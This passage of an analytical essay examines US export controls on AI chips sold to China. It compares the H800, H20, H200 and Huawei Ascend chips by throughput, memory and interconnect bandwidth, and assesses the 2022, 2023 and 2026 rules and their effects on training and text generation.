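| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 | 0.48 | 287,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 | 0.96 | 621,000 |
| All four | 2,861,000 | | 1,041,000 | | 2,809,000 |

Measured by memory bandwidth, the four stocks are worth 2.7 times as much, and nearly all the difference comes from H20s. This is an upper estimate of their value for running models, because serving many users at once takes more arithmetic for each byte read, as does processing the user's prompt. Patel and colleagues nevertheless consider the H20 more efficient than the H100 for DeepSeek's services, because it has more memory and more bandwidth.

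The H20 is probably worth somewhat more than 0.15 H100-equivalents in training too, because its tensor cores spend less time waiting for data. In the earlier example, with an H800 at 50% MFU and an H20 at 89%, the H20 trains at about 27% of the H800's speed.

Peak throughput may overstate what Huawei's chips can do. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance in DeepSeek's testing, compared with 77% going by peak throughput. They take 60% of the H100's peak to get 593 TFLOP/s. However, they also cite tests in which H100s reached only 700–750 TFLOP/s on matrix multiplication, and 60% of that is 420–450 TFLOP/s. The lower figure seems more natural, since DeepSeek was presumably comparing measured speeds.

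Valuing each 910C at 0.60 H100e instead of 0.77 lowers China's total by about 109,000 H100e, nearly as much as leaving out every H800.

Performance in large training runs is harder to judge. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN, Huawei's software platform, as unstable and poorly documented, and that many Chinese teams run finished models on Huawei's chips but keep their Nvidia GPUs for training. Huawei can connect 384 chips in one high-speed system, which may help utilisation. Chinese companies have also begun to report larger runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but the MFU cannot be calculated from the chip count and model size alone.

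### One unit or two?

Separate units for training and for running models would show these differences. A training unit could multiply each chip's peak throughput by the MFU it achieves relative to the H100, and a unit for generating text could use memory bandwidth. A single unit is not enough to describe Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. According to Epoch AI, it comes in two versions with the same arithmetic throughput, so both count as about 0.5 H100e. One has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and is meant for processing prompts, while the other has 4 TB/s and suits generating text.

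The drawback of a unit based on training performance is that a chip's relative MFU varies with the software and the model, as ByteDance's and DeepSeek's runs on H800s showed. Analysts would have to estimate it for every total, and two of them could get different results from identical chip counts. Peak throughput is usually known, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

Peak throughput therefore works well enough for adding up a country's chips, as long as the analyst also publishes the number of each type. Readers can then weight the chips by use. For training, they can count an H800 as 0.8 to 1.0 H100s, an H20 as perhaps 0.15 to 0.3 and a 910C as 0.6 or less. For generating text, an H800 counts as about 1.0 and an H20 may count as more.

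## Does limiting the link between chips restrain training?

The October 2022 export rule let Nvidia sell China a chip with the H100's full arithmetic speed as long as the links between chips were slow enough. The US government dropped the link-speed test a year later. Whether the test was a mistake depends on how much training the slower links prevented and how easily buyers could compensate for them.

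### The case that the cut was too weak

Chinese laboratories trained leading models on H800s, and DeepSeek did so at an MFU that would be ordinary on H100s. Buyers could also make up for the slower link by buying more chips. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the calculated loss is at most about 6%, so roughly 6% more chips would cover it. At a relative throughput of 0.8, near the worst case for a whole run, a laboratory would need 25% more. A cluster of 2,048 H800s would therefore need between 130 and 510 extra chips. At $30,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, they would cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting servers and electricity.

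The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a more general version of this argument in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which opposes selling China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The paper argues that where buyers can network chips in similar ways, the speed of a single chip has little strategic importance and the cost of a given total performance matters more. It estimates that Chinese laboratories could build H200 training clusters as powerful as American clusters of newer Blackwell chips at about 50% higher cost. A link limit could in principle undermine this argument by making chips harder to combine, but the H800's limit was too mild to do so.

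The limit's weak effect on training may be due more to where the threshold was set than to the choice of parameter. DeepSeek's method of forwarding tokens needs only about 100 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction, and the H800 achieved 160 GB/s. Nvidia could therefore have cut the link's total bandwidth across both directions from 400 GB/s to roughly 250 GB/s without slowing this traffic.

A tighter limit would have slowed a dense model more. In the earlier tensor-parallel example, with no overlap, the forward pass takes 36% longer on the H800 than on the H100. With the link cut to 200 GB/s, it would take twice as long as on the H100. But a laboratory could avoid much of that slowdown by splitting each layer over fewer GPUs and using more pipeline parallelism.

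### The case that it did hold training back

If Ben Thompson is right that DeepSeek's design makes sense only on H800s, the reduced bandwidth between chips made training harder. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, so it needed more memory on each GPU, and it used 15% of each chip's processing blocks for communication. It also spent engineering time that a laboratory with faster links might have spent on the model.

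The published results may understate how much the slower link reduces throughput, because laboratories seldom publish the MFU of runs that went badly. DeepSeek and ByteDance are also unusually good at training efficiently. A weaker team using tensor parallelism might have overlapped little of its communication with computation and lost about a fifth of its throughput.

An H100 owner training the same model would have wanted nearly all of DeepSeek's methods too. Once a developer publishes its code, as DeepSeek did with its communication library, others need less engineering work to cope with slower links. Published code does not weaken a limit on the number of chips in this way.

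### The case that the number of chips mattered more

The best evidence for this view is DeepSeek's remark that policy and regulation limited its cluster to just over 2,000 GPUs, although the network was designed for up to 16,384.

If DeepSeek had filled that network and trained for the same 54 days at the same speed per GPU, it could have done 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3.7 × 10²⁴. Giving its 2,048 chips the H100's NVLink would have raised the total to 3.9 × 10²⁴ at most. The larger cluster would probably have been somewhat less efficient per GPU, but with eight times as many GPUs it would still have done far more operations than the smaller cluster with faster NVLink.

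DeepSeek blames policy for the size of its cluster, and that size affected its total compute far more than the link did. But its remark doesn't prove that export controls kept it from filling the other seven-eighths of its network. Zhao and colleagues don't name the policies, and H800 sales were legal from March to October 2023. Another 14,336 chips would have cost about $430 million, so DeepSeek might not have bought them anyway. If SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s is correct, a shortage of H800s also doesn't fully explain the cluster's size.

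### Why the 2023 rule dropped the link test

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would no longer use "interconnect bandwidth" in determining which chips needed a licence (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter.

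The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its 2022 controls because, according to the new rule, it had learned that some chips outside them could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau published no measurements, but its description fits a throughput of 0.8 to 1.0 times that of the controlled chips.

(The document contradicts itself on this change. In one reply to a public comment, the bureau states that it is keeping the transfer-rate test. The new thresholds contain no such test, and the press release is explicit that it is gone.)

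The new rule uses two measures. **Total processing performance** (TPP) is the same product as before, trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip bound for China needs a licence, which the bureau will presumably deny, if it meets either of these conditions:

- Its TPP is 4,800 or more.
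- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Sellers of these chips had to notify the bureau, which had 25 days to object.

The density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main threshold. Nvidia could have sold them with the fastest links under the 2022 rule, which covered only chips that exceeded both the performance and the link-speed limits. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19, so it would fail the new test.

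Removing the link test was enough to restrict the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800. Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. Both chips exceed that threshold, but they also exceed the TPP threshold, so the bureau didn't need the density threshold to restrict them. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that the government told Nvidia the following Monday to apply it at once.

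Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the thresholds for even the notification tier. It does 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Dividing that by the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. The rule no longer limited links and had never limited memory, so Nvidia could leave both fast.

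The move from the H800 to the H20 restrained training much more per chip than limiting the link had. An H20 trains at perhaps 15–30% of an H100's speed, compared with 80–100% for an H800. The move did little to restrain text generation.

The government closed that gap in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Interconnect bandwidth could therefore trigger a licence requirement again.

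### A cap on memory, but not on links

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, the bureau now considers applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

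The rule caps memory bandwidth, but the cap is too high to affect the H200, which has 4,800 GB/s. The limits seem to be based on the other chip named in the rule, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

The rule does not cap the bandwidth of links between chips, so an H200 can keep its full 900 GB/s. Applicants must declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth, which the bureau defines much as it did in 2022, as the total in both directions across all inputs and outputs. An independent US laboratory must then confirm that the chips do not exceed the declared figure. The 2022 rule did the reverse, limiting links between chips and exempting traffic between a chip and its memory.

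| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 | Allowed | Denial likely | Within limits, but no US sales |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed until April 2025 | Within limits, but no US sales |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | Denial likely | Denial likely | Case by case |
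| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | Denial likely | Denial likely | Denial likely |

The entries about US sales refer to a rule that, for each product, the total TPP exported to China cannot exceed half the total shipped to US customers. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its quota would be zero. The H800 therefore could not qualify, even though it is slower than the H200. This removes much of the incentive to design another chip around a threshold.

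*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, to buy the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Nvidia had shipped very few of the chips.

Deliveries then grew quickly. According to a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If these were all H200s at about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, more than two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for all H800 sales. The actual number could be lower, since the revenue may include servers and other equipment.

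On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, for Fox Business, that Nvidia had also left these sales out of its forecast.

The US issued a new rule just before Kress's statement, but she did not connect the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around the controls by using data centres in third countries. The government filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting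 GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned customers.

These measures govern who may use the chips and where, rather than the speed of the links. They could affect far more compute than the H800's slower link did. ChinaTalk put the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad at about one million H100-equivalents. If the slower link cut the output of every H800 in China by 20%, the loss would be 23,000 H100-equivalents.

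### What a link limit would do now

A 400 GB/s limit would affect training on H200s in eight-GPU servers about as much as it did on the H800, because the two chips have the same peak throughput. It would have a larger effect on a server such as Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects up to 72 GPUs by NVLink.

In such a system, the expert traffic that DeepSeek had to send over InfiniBand can all travel over NVLink, so a limit on NVLink would apply to all of it. The ratio *R*, which compares an expert layer's arithmetic time with its communication time, shows how much is at stake. For DeepSeek-V3's experts in BF16:

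| GB200 system | Link speed, one way (GB/s) | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs, full NVLink | 900 | 1.1 |
| 72 GPUs, NVLink cut to the H800's speed | 200 | 0.25 |
| Experts spread over small servers, 50 GB/s network | 50 | 0.06 |

At the H800's link speed, the transfers would take four times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Limiting how many GPUs may share an NVLink network would be harsher still, because it would push the traffic back onto the ordinary network. The 2022 rule limited only the speed of each chip's links, not the size of the group. (These ratios leave out savings like DeepSeek's practice of sending one copy of a token per server.)

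A limit on how many chips can be linked together would be harder to enforce than a limit on the chips themselves. The Institute for Progress thinks buyers may be able to connect H200s in networks as large as Blackwell's. A US limit would not affect Huawei's 384-chip systems. For now, it would also slow few Blackwell systems in China, because the United States does not allow their export there.

Much of the demand for compute now comes from generating text, either for users or during reinforcement learning. Corvino estimates that AI services in China need more than three times as many chips as training does. The effect of a link limit on text generation depends on how many answers the GPUs produce at once.

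Take Llama 3 70B in BF16, split over eight H100s by tensor parallelism. To produce one token, each GPU reads 17.5 GB of parameters from its memory, which takes 5.2 ms. It sends only about 4.6 MB to the other GPUs, which takes 0.01 ms on an H100 and 0.02 ms on an H800. For a single user, the slower link adds about 0.2% to the time. (Fixed delays in starting each transfer would add more, but on both chips.)

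If the same GPUs serve 100 users at once, they still read the parameters once per step, but they send 100 times as much data. The transfers then take 1.0 ms on H100s and 2.3 ms on H800s. If the transfers don't overlap with other work, each step takes about 20% longer on the H800s, similar to the slowdown in the worst training runs. Halving the memory bandwidth instead would make each step about 84% longer. Limiting memory bandwidth therefore restrains this kind of work much more than limiting the link, but the 2026 cap leaves the H200 with over 40% more memory bandwidth than the H800.
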